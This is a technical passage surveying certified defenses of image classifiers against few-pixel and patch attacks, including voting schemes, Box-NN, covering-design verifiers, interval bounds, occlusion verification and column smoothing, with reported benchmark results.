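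Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the idea to classifiers that return several labels, as image-labeling services and search engines often do. Suppose the model returns the m most frequent labels. Let p be the share of the label to be certified, and let q₁, …, q_m be the shares of its m strongest rivals, starting with the weakest of them. The label stays on the list if

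p − Δ > (q₁ + … + q_t + Δ) / t for at least one t between 1 and m.

To remove the label from the list, the attacker must raise all m rivals to at least the label's share of the copies. The attacker controls only a share Δ of the copies and has to divide it among the rivals. The t weakest rivals together get at most q₁ + … + q_t + Δ, so at least one of them gets at most this sum divided by t, which is the right-hand side of the condition.

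For example, suppose a label has 40% of the copies and its strongest rivals have 20%, 15% and 10%. If the model returns one label, the condition requires Δ < 0.1. On ImageNet with k = 1,000, this certifies the prediction against up to 5 altered pixels, ignoring sampling error. If the model returns three labels, setting t = 3 gives 0.4 − Δ > (0.45 + Δ)/3, or Δ < 0.1875. This raises the limit to 10 pixels. The simpler condition would certify nothing here, since 40% is less than half.

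Jia and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the base classifier, nobody can derive a larger radius for a single returned label from the same vote shares. For several labels, they prove that the best possible radius is at most one pixel larger than theirs.

On ImageNet, the correct label provably stayed among the top three predictions for 69.2% of test images when an attacker could change any 5 pixels. Converting an L2 certificate from Gaussian noise to a number of pixels gave the same guarantee for only 9.0%. The conversion has to allow for all three channels of all five pixels changing by their full range, which is an L2 distance of √15 ≈ 3.9, well beyond the radii at which L2 certificates are useful.

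### Voting over disjoint groups of pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, dispense with random sampling. They divide the pixels into T groups with no pixel in common and train a separate small network on each group. An altered pixel can then change at most one vote. Changing a vote from the leading label to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two, so the certified radius is half the gap, rounded down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap counts as one smaller.)

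On CIFAR-10, the defense used 115 networks, each of which receives about 9 of the image's 1,024 pixels. If 55 networks vote for "cat" and 28 for "dog", the gap is 27 and the certified radius is 13 pixels. After 13 votes change from "cat" to "dog", "cat" still leads by 42 to 41, but a fourteenth would reverse the result. The pixels are grouped in a regular pattern, with every 115th pixel going to the same network. Each network therefore receives pixels from across the whole image, which raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over random groups.

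In this example, the 32 networks that voted for neither animal contribute nothing to the guarantee. A run-off election uses them. All networks first vote as before to select two finalists, then each votes for the finalist it scores higher. An attacker can defeat the winner by keeping it out of the final or by making it lose the second round, so the certified radius is the smaller of the bounds for these two attacks. The run-off raised the median radius from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

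Hammoudeh and Lowd also measured randomized ablation with the improved analysis by Jia and colleagues, and found a median radius of 10 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. At that median radius, group voting had higher clean accuracy, with 75.0% against 64.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% against 93.1% on MNIST. At group voting's best radius, its clean accuracy fell to 62.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.2% on MNIST.

Group voting's larger advantage is speed. The improved ablation method classifies 100,000 copies to certify one CIFAR-10 image, which takes 5.4 seconds. Group voting needs one pass through each of the 115 networks, which takes 7 milliseconds, and its certificate has no failure probability. However, group voting takes about ten times as long to train on a single machine. Its guarantee also covers attackers who tamper with the training data. An attacker who changes the same 13 pixels in every training image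 and in the test image still influences at most 13 networks.

### Distance to boxes

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) introduces Box-NN, a classifier that does not use votes. Box-NN stores labeled boxes, each of which sets a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their limits, and Box-NN gives the image the label of the nearest box.

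Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most 1. If the nearest box is at distance 40 and the nearest box with a different label is at distance 67, then changing 13 pixels can at worst make these distances 53 and 54, so the label stays the same. In general, the label is safe as long as the number of changed pixels is less than half the difference between the two distances.

Pal and colleagues arrived at this design through a theorem about data. If some classifier is wrong on at most a share δ of images when an attacker may change ε of the n pixel values, then a share 1 − δ of the images in at least one class must lie in a region that fills at most a fraction C·exp(−ε²/n) of the image space, where C is a constant that depends on the classifier. They call such data localized. They also prove a partial converse, that a robust classifier exists if the regions for different classes are far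 enough apart.

The theorem gives only a weak bound at the radii certified so far. For 13 pixels on MNIST, exp(−169/784) is about 0.81, and C is at least 1, so the region may fill most of the image space. The practical case for boxes rests on the measured radii, which have medians of 13 on MNIST and 22 on Fashion-MNIST (28 × 28 grayscale images of clothing). When few pixels change, the voting methods can still certify more images than boxes can. Pal and colleagues say their main limitation is that good boxes are hard to learn for more complicated datasets, and they report no results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

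The table collects the median certified radii in pixels. A dash marks combinations for which these works give no result.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement (Lee and colleagues) | 4 | – | – | 1 channel |
| Randomized ablation (Levine and Feizi) | 8 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Ablation with tighter analysis (Jia and colleagues) | 10 | – | 10 | – |
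| Disjoint groups with run-off (Hammoudeh and Lowd) | 12 | – | 13 | – |
| Box-NN (Pal and colleagues) | 13 | 22 | – | – |

### Exact verification for a few pixels

All of these defenses replace the ordinary classifier with a different procedure. Another approach is to leave an ordinary network unchanged and try to prove that no change to t pixels alters its label. Verification programs can already do this for a fixed set of pixels. They let those pixels take any value, calculate bounds on the network's scores, and check whether the original label must still have the highest score.

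Checking every set of pixels individually is impractical because there are so many. An MNIST image has 1.6 × 10^10 sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five and 3.2 × 10^14 sets of six. At 16 milliseconds per check, a typical time on a modern graphics processor, checking every set of four would take about eight years, and checking every set of six would take over 160,000 years.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid checking every set of t pixels separately, which the same group introduced in an earlier program, Calzone. If the label is stable when 34 particular pixels vary freely, it is also stable when any four of them do. The program therefore needs to check only a collection of larger blocks, chosen so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call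 this a covering design. For example, with seven pixels, the blocks {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7} and {1,3,7} cover all 21 possible pairs, so seven checks replace 21.

If a check fails, the block may contain a successful attack, or the bounds may be too loose. The program then covers the block with smaller ones and checks those. If a block of only t pixels still fails, the program passes it to a slower, exact solver, which either finds an attack or rules it out. Given enough time, the procedure always reaches the correct answer.

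For five pixels, Calzone's coverings had on average 8.4 times as many blocks as the best known theoretical minimum for blocks of equal size. Finite geometry gives much smaller coverings, but only for certain numbers of points, and 784 isn't one of them. The newer program, CoVerD, starts from a geometric covering of a larger set, picks 784 of its points at random and deletes the rest from every block. In the small example, keeping only pixels 3, 5, 6 and 7 leaves {3,5}, {3,6}, {5,7}, {5,6}, {6,7}, {3,7} and one empty block, and these still cover all six pairs. CoVerD's blocks vary in size, and for five pixels its coverings have on average 15% fewer blocks than the minimum for blocks of equal size.

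Shapira and colleagues describe one run in detail, for an MNIST image and four changed pixels. The program had 50 coverings to choose from, including one with 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels, but only 66% of sampled blocks of that size passed the check. It chose a covering with 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels, of which about 94% passed. Including the smaller blocks it checked when larger ones failed, the program made 659,326 checks in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors, without using the exact solver.

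Where the network was robust, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also proved robustness to six changed pixels for some images within 42 minutes.

### Verification results from 2026

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the fastest of these programs, which uses linear functions that bound the network's scores from below. The worst effect of changing five pixels on such a function is easy to calculate, because it is the sum of the five largest decreases that individual pixels can cause. This sum covers every set of five pixels at once, but the resulting bound is often too loose to prove anything.

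If the bound fails, FocusBranch can split the problem into 784 cases, such as "pixel 1 and any four others" and "pixel 2 and any four others". Most pixels can do little damage, so a case that includes one of them has a smaller worst-case total and often passes. The program splits only the failed cases further by fixing a second pixel. It can also use covering designs, and it tests a sample of cases beforehand to estimate which strategy will be faster.

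Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, 11 of them on 100 images each and the other two on 10. They first searched for successful attacks and left out every image with a known attack. The table gives the share of the remaining images that each program verified, usually with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The version of CoVerD used for comparison is from 2026 and also uses the sum of the largest effects. The tests with four to six pixels leave out the largest network and the only one for CIFAR-10.

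| Changed pixels | Images without a known attack | FocusBranch | Improved CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 740 | 86.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% | 20.3% |

For five pixels, successful proofs took FocusBranch an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones.

These shares leave out the images with known attacks, so they are not certified accuracies. One of the fully connected networks classified all 100 MNIST images correctly, but 54 of them had a known attack that changed at most six pixels, so no verifier can certify them at that radius. The convolutional network with the best results was proven robust to changes of up to six pixels on 55 of its 100 images. Its median certified radius on this sample is therefore at least 6, compared with 8 to 13 for the defenses designed for this kind of attack.

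The other obstacle is the size of networks and images. The largest network that Deng and colleagues tested has 34,688 neurons, and successful proofs for it took 13 minutes on average, even for three pixels. On CIFAR-10, they tried only ten images, with three changed pixels, and verified four of the images. A 224 × 224 image has about 2 × 10^13 sets of three pixels, which is more than the number of five-pixel sets in an MNIST image, and the networks that classify such large images are also much larger.

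### What 16 pixels amount to on a real object

The median radius of 16 pixels is 0.03% of a 224 × 224 image. The pixels may lie anywhere and take any color, so the guarantee covers 16 dead pixels on a camera sensor, provided that later processing doesn't spread the defects to neighboring pixels. It also covers a tiny mark on an object. In the photograph of the road junction, the stop sign is about 63 pixels wide, so if the real sign is 75 cm wide, each pixel corresponds to 1.2 cm. An upright square mark three pixels wide can touch 4 × 4 pixels if it isn't aligned with the pixel grid, so the guarantee covers such marks up to about 3.5 cm wide. Once the car has halved its distance to the sign, the same mark can touch 49 pixels and is no longer covered.

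The 32 × 32 sticker changes up to 1,024 pixels, 64 times as many as the median radius. Drawing more samples cannot close this gap, because for ρ = 1,024, Δ stays below 0.5 only if k is at most 33. The base classifier would then have to recognize the picture almost every time from 33 random pixels out of 50,176. Even keeping 500 pixels reduced clean accuracy to 52.8% in Levine and Feizi's ImageNet test. Voting over disjoint groups has the same problem, because withstanding 1,024 changed votes requires a lead of at least 2,048. That would take at least 2,048 networks, each given about 24 pixels, and with exactly that many, all of them would have to vote for the correct label.

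## Bounding a network's response to patches and occlusions

A sticker's pixels lie side by side, so a defense against stickers doesn't have to withstand 1,024 scattered pixels. Two early defenses used this adjacency to find the patch and weaken it before classification. Neither came with a proof, and Chiang and colleagues broke both before proposing the first patch certificate.

Digital watermarking, which Hayes published in 2018, measures how sensitive the classifier's error is to each pixel and blanks out regions where many sensitive pixels lie close together. Colors inside an adversarial patch tend to change sharply from one pixel to the next, so local gradient smoothing, by Naseer and colleagues, darkens regions with sharp changes. It multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, where g measures the local sharpness and λ sets the strength of the effect.

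Both defenses did well against an attack that optimized the patch for the network without the defense. Chiang and colleagues included the defense in the optimization. For local gradient smoothing, they computed the gradient of the error through the smoothing step. For watermarking, they blanked out the region as usual, but because that step has no useful gradient, they computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with patches restricted to a corner of the image.

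| Defense | Patch size | Attack ignores the defense | Attack includes the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% |

On CIFAR-10, watermarking was more accurate on images with a 5 × 5 patch from the simpler attack (59.3%) than on images with no patch (45.3%). The defense always removes something, and without a patch it removes part of the object. Under the stronger attack, its accuracy fell to 15.6%.

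### Passing intervals through a network

To avoid another round of attack and repair, Chiang and colleagues adapted interval bound propagation, which other researchers had developed for L-infinity changes. The method passes a range of possible values for each pixel through the network, instead of a single value. A pixel inside the patch may take any value from 0 to 1, while a pixel outside it keeps its exact value.

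In a small example, an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, and a network has a layer with two units, u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. The network replaces negative results with 0 (called ReLU), then scores the label "stop" as 2u and the label "yield" as v. Without an attack, the scores are 2.2 and 0.5, so the network outputs "stop".

If a one-pixel patch covers x₂, then u lies between 0.8 and 1.8, and v lies between −0.2 and 0.8, or between 0 and 0.8 after the ReLU. The score for "stop" is at least 1.6 and the score for "yield" is at most 0.8, so no patch at this position can change the label.

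If the patch covers x₁ instead, u lies between 0.3 and 1.3, and v between 0 and 0.7 after the ReLU. The lower bound on the "stop" score is now 0.6 and the upper bound on "yield" is 0.7, so the check fails even though no attack exists. "Stop" scores lowest when the covered pixel is black, while "yield" scores highest when that pixel is white. The intervals don't capture that both scores depend on the same pixel, so the method combines two extremes that cannot occur together.

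For a layer with weights W and biases b, let c be the midpoints of the incoming intervals and d half their widths. The outgoing intervals are then

Wc + b ± |W|d,

where |W| contains the weights without their signs. For the unit v in the first case, c = (0.8, 0.5) and d = (0, 0.5), so the interval is 0.3 ± 0.5. A ReLU is applied to both ends of an interval separately.

The example also shows that a certificate has to cover every patch position, because the attacker chooses the position and a guarantee for one doesn't extend to the others. For a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, the method passes 784 sets of intervals through the network, one for each position, and takes the worst result for each rival label.

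### Training for tight intervals

The intervals are usually far too wide to certify an ordinary network, so Chiang and colleagues train the network on the bounds. They compute the correct label's guaranteed lead over each rival label and train the network to increase the smallest leads. They start with intervals of zero width and widen them gradually, because training is otherwise unstable.

Training on all patch positions multiplies the computation by several hundred, but at most one position per rival label determines the worst case, so most of the added work does not affect the result. Chiang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce this computation. The first picks a few positions at random. The second trains another network to predict the worst positions and samples from those. The third merges the intervals of neighboring positions after the first layer, keeping the lowest lower bound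 and the highest upper bound, so later layers have fewer sets of intervals to process.

The next table compares the sampling methods on one four-layer network, for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10. Certification always checks all 784 positions, so sampling during training doesn't weaken the guarantee.

| Positions per image in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time on one graphics processor |
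|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 34.0% | 25.0% | 74 hours |
| 1 random | 42.7% | 11.0% | 0.6 hours |
| 10 random | 38.4% | 21.9% | 1 hour |
| 10 predicted | 36.1% | 23.0% | 4 hours |

Merging positions in groups of four saved much less time than sampling. It cut training time by about a fifth and lowered certified accuracy to 24.2%. The time saved by sampling is better used to train a larger network. A wide five-layer network trained on 20 random positions reached 30.3% certified accuracy after 15 hours of training, while training it on all positions would have taken about 15 days.

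### Certified accuracy, and why ImageNet was out of reach

These are the main results, with patches allowed anywhere in the image. The attack column is from 400 images per dataset.

| Dataset and network | Patch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 2 × 2 | 98.5% | 93.9% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, small | 5 × 5 | 92.9% | 66.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 2 × 2 | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.6% |
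| CIFAR-10, small | 5 × 5 | 33.9% | 29.1% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 2 × 2 | 65.8% | – | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 5 × 5 | 47.8% | – | 30.3% |

Accuracy under attack is at most about four points above certified accuracy, so the intervals are fairly tight after this training. The certified accuracy of 24.9% is also higher than the accuracy either heuristic defense kept against 5 × 5 patches when the attack accounted for the defense (15.6% for watermarking and 0.5% for smoothing).

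The price is clean accuracy. Chiang and colleagues put the large network's clean accuracy at around 89%, apparently with ordinary training, and certificate training for 5 × 5 patches brings it down to 47.8%. They considered the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Checking a 32 × 32 sticker on a 224 × 224 image would take 37,249 passes for a single certificate, however cheap the training was. Deeper networks also give the intervals more layers in which to widen. (Later defenses that vote over small parts of the image or mask the patch out reach much higher accuracies.)

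### Other shapes and scattered pixels

Interval bounds work for patches of any shape, because they only require a list of the pixels that may change. In principle, they could certify a network against eyeglass frames directly, without treating the frames as a large rectangle. Chiang and colleagues tested whether a network trained on square patches could be certified against other shapes of about the same size.

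On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 30.3% for squares of 25 pixels, 29.0% for straight lines, 30.1% for diamonds and 25.1% for the worst rectangle. Some of these shapes had slightly more than 25 pixels. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% for squares to 53.6% for diamonds and 32.4% for lines. A 25-pixel line crosses nearly the whole width of an MNIST image, so it can cut through every stroke of a digit. Although the training carries over to new shapes, each shape needs its own certificate, so each of these figures comes from a separate check of that shape in all its positions.

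The method can also certify against changes to any k pixels, adjacent or not, without checking every possible set. A pixel can change by at most 1, so k pixels can move a first-layer unit by at most the sum of its k largest absolute weights. With weights 3, −2, 1 and 0.5 and k = 2, the unit moves by at most 5. The method bounds later layers with ordinary intervals.

For ten changed pixels on MNIST, this gave 86.8% certified accuracy, compared with 29.2% for the randomized ablation of Levine and Feizi. On CIFAR-10, it had lower certified accuracy than randomized ablation (25.6% against 45.0%) and lower clean accuracy (37.0% against 78.3%). These results come from fully connected networks, in which each first-layer unit receives the whole image. Convolutional networks, whose units receive small windows, did worse, with 75.9% certified accuracy for four pixels on MNIST, compared with 90.8% for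 fully connected networks. The bound assumes the attacker can change k pixels separately for each unit, and four changed pixels in each 3 × 3 window would amount to almost half the image.

### Occlusions as extra layers

If an interval check fails, an attack may or may not exist. For ordinary networks, *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses an exact solver to determine whether one does, given enough time.

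They study occlusion, where something such as a strip of tape hides part of the object. A uniform occlusion gives all covered pixels the same fixed color. A multiform occlusion can change each covered pixel separately, by at most ε. The occluding rectangle may also lie between pixels, which earlier verifiers for uniform occlusions didn't allow.

Guo and colleagues write the occlusion itself as a small network and attach it in front of the classifier. Its inputs include the position of the rectangle, and its output is the occluded image. For a rectangle that starts at row a and is h rows high, the share of row i that it covers is

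rᵢ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − i) − ReLU(i + 1 − a − h)).

The same formula gives the share cⱼ for each column. The pixel in row i and column j is covered to degree s = ReLU(rᵢ + cⱼ − 1), and a uniform occlusion of color μ changes its value from x to x + s(μ − x).

In one of their examples, the image has the values 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row. A black one-pixel occlusion lies in the right-hand column, halfway between the rows, so a = 1.5. It covers half of each right-hand pixel, changing their values to 0.3 and 0.36. If the occlusion moves to the point midway between all four pixels, s is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 and nothing changes, whereas a real camera would mix about a quarter of the black into each pixel. To match this, the network would have to multiply the two shares, which ReLU layers can't do exactly. For larger rectangles, the error affects only the corners.

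Marabou, an existing solver for neural networks, checks the combined network. It treats each ReLU as two cases, one where the value passes through and one where it becomes 0, and searches for a combination that gives a wrong label a higher score than the correct one. A network with 600 ReLUs has up to 2^600 combinations, so the solver has to rule out most of them many at a time. Guo and colleagues make the search easier by splitting the range of positions into smaller parts and testing the most likely wrong label first.

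The tests used fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs on MNIST and GTSRB. On the medium MNIST network, with 600 ReLUs, 25 of 30 images were robust to 5 × 5 multiform occlusions that changed pixels by up to 0.05. At 0.40, the largest bound tested, only 8 were robust, and each proof took 340 seconds on average. For uniform occlusions, verifying the largest MNIST network took three to five minutes per image on a 32-core workstation. A direct translation of the problem into solver constraints timed out on the largest networks.

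### Fixed colors and free content

A patch certificate holds for any values of the covered pixels, so it also applies to uniform and multiform occlusions of the same size at whole-pixel positions. An occlusion at a fractional pixel position touches one more row and one more column, so a certificate for 6 × 6 patches covers 5 × 5 occlusions at any position.

A proof of robustness to occlusion doesn't establish robustness to arbitrary patches. A proof for black squares doesn't cover gray ones, and even a proof for every single color doesn't cover patterned ones. The multiform results aren't patch certificates either, because a change of 0.40 can't turn a black pixel white. But if a plain black square changes the label, no certificate against patches of that size can be valid for the image.

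Letting an occlusion's content vary freely also makes the problem harder to compute. Guo and colleagues state that occlusion verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even for uniform occlusions. This means a proposed attack is quick to check, but no known method always finds one or rules it out in time polynomial in the problem's size. Their proof for the uniform case has a gap, because it shows only that the task is a special case of a problem known to be NP-complete, and special cases can be easier. The task is easier with one fixed color and whole-pixel positions, since running the network once for each position gives the answer. A 5 × 5 square has 576 positions on an MNIST image.

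*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies networks whose hidden units output only +1 or −1. It proves that deciding whether a harmful patch exists is NP-complete when the patch's content can be chosen freely. The proof translates a logical formula into a network and lets each pixel stand for one variable, with white for true and black for false. Finding a harmful patch means finding values that make the formula true. The construction needs a patch as large as the image, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for small patches.

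If the patch has a single color c, the problem is easy even when the attacker may choose c. At a fixed position, the input to each first-layer unit is a linear function of c, so the unit's output switches at most once as c increases. For example, if the inputs to two units are 2c − 1 and 4c − 1, the units switch at c = 0.5 and c = 0.25, so testing the colors 0, 0.25 and 0.5 covers all the others. A first layer of 100 units needs at most 101 tests per position, or about 58,000 for the 5 × 5 square on MNIST. In ReLU networks, later layers can add more switching points, so these colors would not be enough.

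### Newer verifiers

Two recent methods try to make free content more manageable. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, avoid checking positions one at a time. They divide the image into fixed groups of four pixels and assume that the attacker picks k groups and changes each by an L2 distance of at most ε. Choosing the groups is the expensive part. They replace it with a single limit on the whole image,

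Σ_g ‖change in group g‖₂ ≤ kε,

which lets the attacker divide the same total among more groups. Every original attack satisfies this limit, so a proof for the larger set is valid for the smaller one. In a test on images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, the new limit increased the attacker's best result by only 0.34% on average. The computation took 0.08 seconds instead of 116 on the largest network tried.

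On full MNIST images, the method verified 91% of 100 samples for an adversarially trained network with two layers of 20 units. The best of three general-purpose verifiers reached 70%, although these verifiers work with balls around the whole image rather than with groups of pixels. On a larger network with ordinary training, two of the verifiers did better than the method, with 84% against its 69%. Each test considered only one wrong label.

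The perturbation set models a sticker poorly. With ε = 0.10, the attacker can change all four pixels of a group by 0.05 each. An unrestricted 2 × 2 patch can change each pixel by up to 1, which requires ε = 2, and it can overlap four groups. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that fixed groups may not capture real patch shapes and that they tested only small, fully connected networks.

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) ask how much of the possible patch content is harmless. Their program PREMAP2 fixes one patch position and computes a linear lower bound on the correct label's lead. Any content that keeps this bound above zero is provably safe. The program then splits the problem at individual ReLUs to enlarge the safe region, and uses random sampling to estimate what share of all possible content falls inside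 that region. It handles convolutional networks, which an earlier version couldn't. They ran it for up to ten minutes per case on 32 × 32 images, with patches from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels at random positions.

Even a very high share of harmless contents does not protect against a deliberate patch, because an attacker looks for the harmful ones, however rare. The share can also mislead about accidental patches if all contents count equally, because nearly all of them look like random noise. Patches whose 75 color values are all above 0.9, which include every plain white 5 × 5 sticker, make up 10^−75 of the total. PREMAP2 lets the user give more weight to likely contents, but an estimate for dirt, tape or glare would depend heavily on those weights.

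## Voting over small parts of the image

The interval method calculates how a patch can change the numbers inside a network. A defense can also limit a patch's influence by combining many votes, each based on a small part of the image. Suppose a network labels 32 narrow strips of a photograph one at a time, and a sticker overlaps eight of them. The sticker doesn't alter the other 24 strips, so their votes stay the same. If one label has a large enough lead among those 24 votes, the sticker can't change the result, whatever it shows.

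Levine and Feizi turned this idea into a certified defense in 2020, which they called derandomized smoothing. They also certified ImageNet images, which Chiang and colleagues had considered infeasible with interval bounds.

### Blocks and columns

The defense blanks out all but one small region of the image, gives the result to a base classifier, and repeats this for every position of the region. The region is a square of s × s pixels in block smoothing and a full-height vertical band s pixels wide in column smoothing. A region that runs over one edge continues at the opposite edge, so an image of width w and height h has w·h blocks and w bands.

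As in randomized ablation, a null value marks the hidden pixels, and the base classifier trains on images with pixels hidden in the same way. The classifier gives a vote to every label whose score exceeds a threshold θ, so one region can produce votes for several labels or for none. The label with the most votes wins, and ties go to the label that comes first in the label list.

An m × m patch overlaps (m + s − 1)² of the blocks, or m + s − 1 of the bands. Their votes are exposed, so the attacker may be able to change them. Keeping adjacent pixels rather than scattered ones lowers the risk of including part of the patch. If a 3 × 3 patch lies in an 8 × 8 image, four pixels picked at random include an altered one 46% of the time, while a 2 × 2 block overlaps the patch in only 16 of its 64 positions, or 25%.

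### The column certificate and its proof

Let n_c be the number of bands that vote for label c in the original image. Label c wins under every possible m × m patch if, for every other label c′,

n_c ≥ n_c′ + 2(m + s − 1) + e,

where e is 1 if c′ comes before c in the list and would therefore win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The proof has four steps.

1. Let the patch cover columns i to i + m − 1. A band that starts at column x covers columns x to x + s − 1. The two overlap exactly when x lies between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1, which allows m + s − 1 values of x. If some of these values fall to the left of the image, they stand for bands that wrap around from the right edge, and the number stays the same.
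2. Every other band contains only original pixels. The base classifier receives the same input as before, so it returns the same votes.
3. In each exposed band, the attacker can at worst remove a vote for c and add one for c′. The lead of c over c′ therefore shrinks by at most 2(m + s − 1).
4. The condition leaves c at least level with c′ if c wins ties, and at least one vote ahead if it doesn't. So c still wins.

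The same argument works for blocks, with (m + s − 1)² exposed votes.

On CIFAR-10, a 5 × 5 patch can affect 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 votes when the bands are four pixels wide. Suppose 24 bands vote for "cat" and 8 for "dog". At worst, the patch would turn eight "cat" votes into "dog" votes, leaving a 16 to 16 tie. Ties go to the class listed first, which here is "cat", so the certificate holds. If "dog" had won by 24 to 8, the certificate would fail by one vote.

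A certificate against any 25 altered pixels would also cover this patch, but it limits the base classifier much more. In randomized ablation, the chance Δ of including an altered pixel exceeds one half once the base classifier receives more than 27 of the 1,024 pixels. By contrast, a four-pixel band contains 128 pixels, and only a quarter of the bands touch the patch. When Levine and Feizi applied randomized ablation to 25 altered pixels, their best model kept 25 pixels and reached 13.3% certified and 68.3% clean accuracy. Against 5 × 5 patches, column smoothing reached 57.6% certified and 83.8% clean accuracy, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for the interval method. Column smoothing took about 2.5 hours to train on one graphics processor.

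On ImageNet, the patches measured 42 × 42 pixels and the bands were 25 pixels wide. A patch can therefore affect up to 66 votes, so the winning class needs a lead of at least 132. On 1,000 test images, certified accuracy was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%.

### Why the certificate needs no sampling

Column smoothing can classify every band in an image because there are few of them, so its vote counts are exact and its certificate has no failure probability.

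Exact counts also let the defense certify more images, because it can use the actual votes for the winner and the runner-up instead of a cautious lower bound on the winner's share. When Levine and Feizi tested column smoothing on CIFAR-10 with four-pixel bands, counting all the bands certified 57.4% of images, while random sampling certified 49.6%.

The exact method can also let the base classifier abstain. This matters on MNIST, where a narrow band beside the digit is often all black. If the classifier must label every band, its votes on these black bands are arbitrary. With bands two pixels wide, allowing abstentions and multiple votes raised certified accuracy from 19.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10, where nearly every band contains some part of the scene, the gain was less than one percentage point. Even with abstentions, the exact method had lower certified accuracy on the MNIST test images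 than the interval method (52.4% against 60.4%), although its clean accuracy was higher.

### How wide the bands should be

A wider band gives the base classifier more of the image but is more likely to overlap the patch. The table shows both effects for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 validation images.

| Band width | Exposed votes (of 32) | Lead needed if the winner wins ties | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
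|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

With 11-pixel bands, the base classifier receives a third of the image and is usually right, but the vote has to be almost unanimous.

A 12 × 12 block contains 144 pixels, slightly more than a four-pixel band, and a 5 × 5 patch again overlaps exactly a quarter of the block positions. These blocks reached a certified accuracy of at most 56.1%, two percentage points lower than columns. Blocks are also much slower, because the base classifier has to label 1,024 of them for each image. Levine and Feizi measured 0.17 seconds per image for blocks and 0.006 seconds for columns.

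They also tried showing the base classifier several separate regions at once. On MNIST, two 4 × 4 blocks did almost as well as the best single block, but two columns did far worse than one.

The votes from one set of bands can certify many patch sizes, because the winning class's lead doesn't depend on the patch. With four-pixel bands, a lead of 16 votes certifies the prediction against a patch 5 pixels wide, and a lead of 24 against one 9 pixels wide, if ties go to the original winner. The best band width was about the same for all the patch sizes in the experiments, so a defender could use one model without knowing the exact patch size.

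### Tall patches and wide patches

The column proof uses only the patch's width, so a certificate for 5 × 5 patches also covers a full-height stripe 5 pixels wide, which contains 160 pixels on CIFAR-10. The certificate also covers several separate stickers if they all lie within one such stripe.

A horizontal strip 25 pixels wide and one pixel high has the same area as a 5 × 5 square, but it touches 28 of the 32 four-pixel vertical bands, so no lead in the vote is large enough to guarantee the prediction. Horizontal bands would handle this strip easily and would suit wide, thin objects such as the eyeglass frames in Wu and colleagues' test, but would fail against tall stripes. On MNIST, horizontal bands certified 45.3% of images against 5 × 5 patches, compared with 53.2% for vertical bands.

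Faint changes to the whole image affect every vote, whichever way the bands run. Under an L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10, column smoothing was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

### Transformers that skip the blank area

A 224-pixel-wide image has 224 bands, so column smoothing must run the base classifier 224 times to label it. Most of each input is blank, but a convolutional network, such as the ResNet-50 that Levine and Feizi used on ImageNet, still processes the blank pixels.

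*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. The network's layers then exchange information among all the tokens. Because each token also records its square's position, the network can leave out the blank ones and still have the positions of the rest. With squares of 16 × 16 pixels, a full image has 196 tokens, while a band 19 pixels wide needs only 28 or 42.

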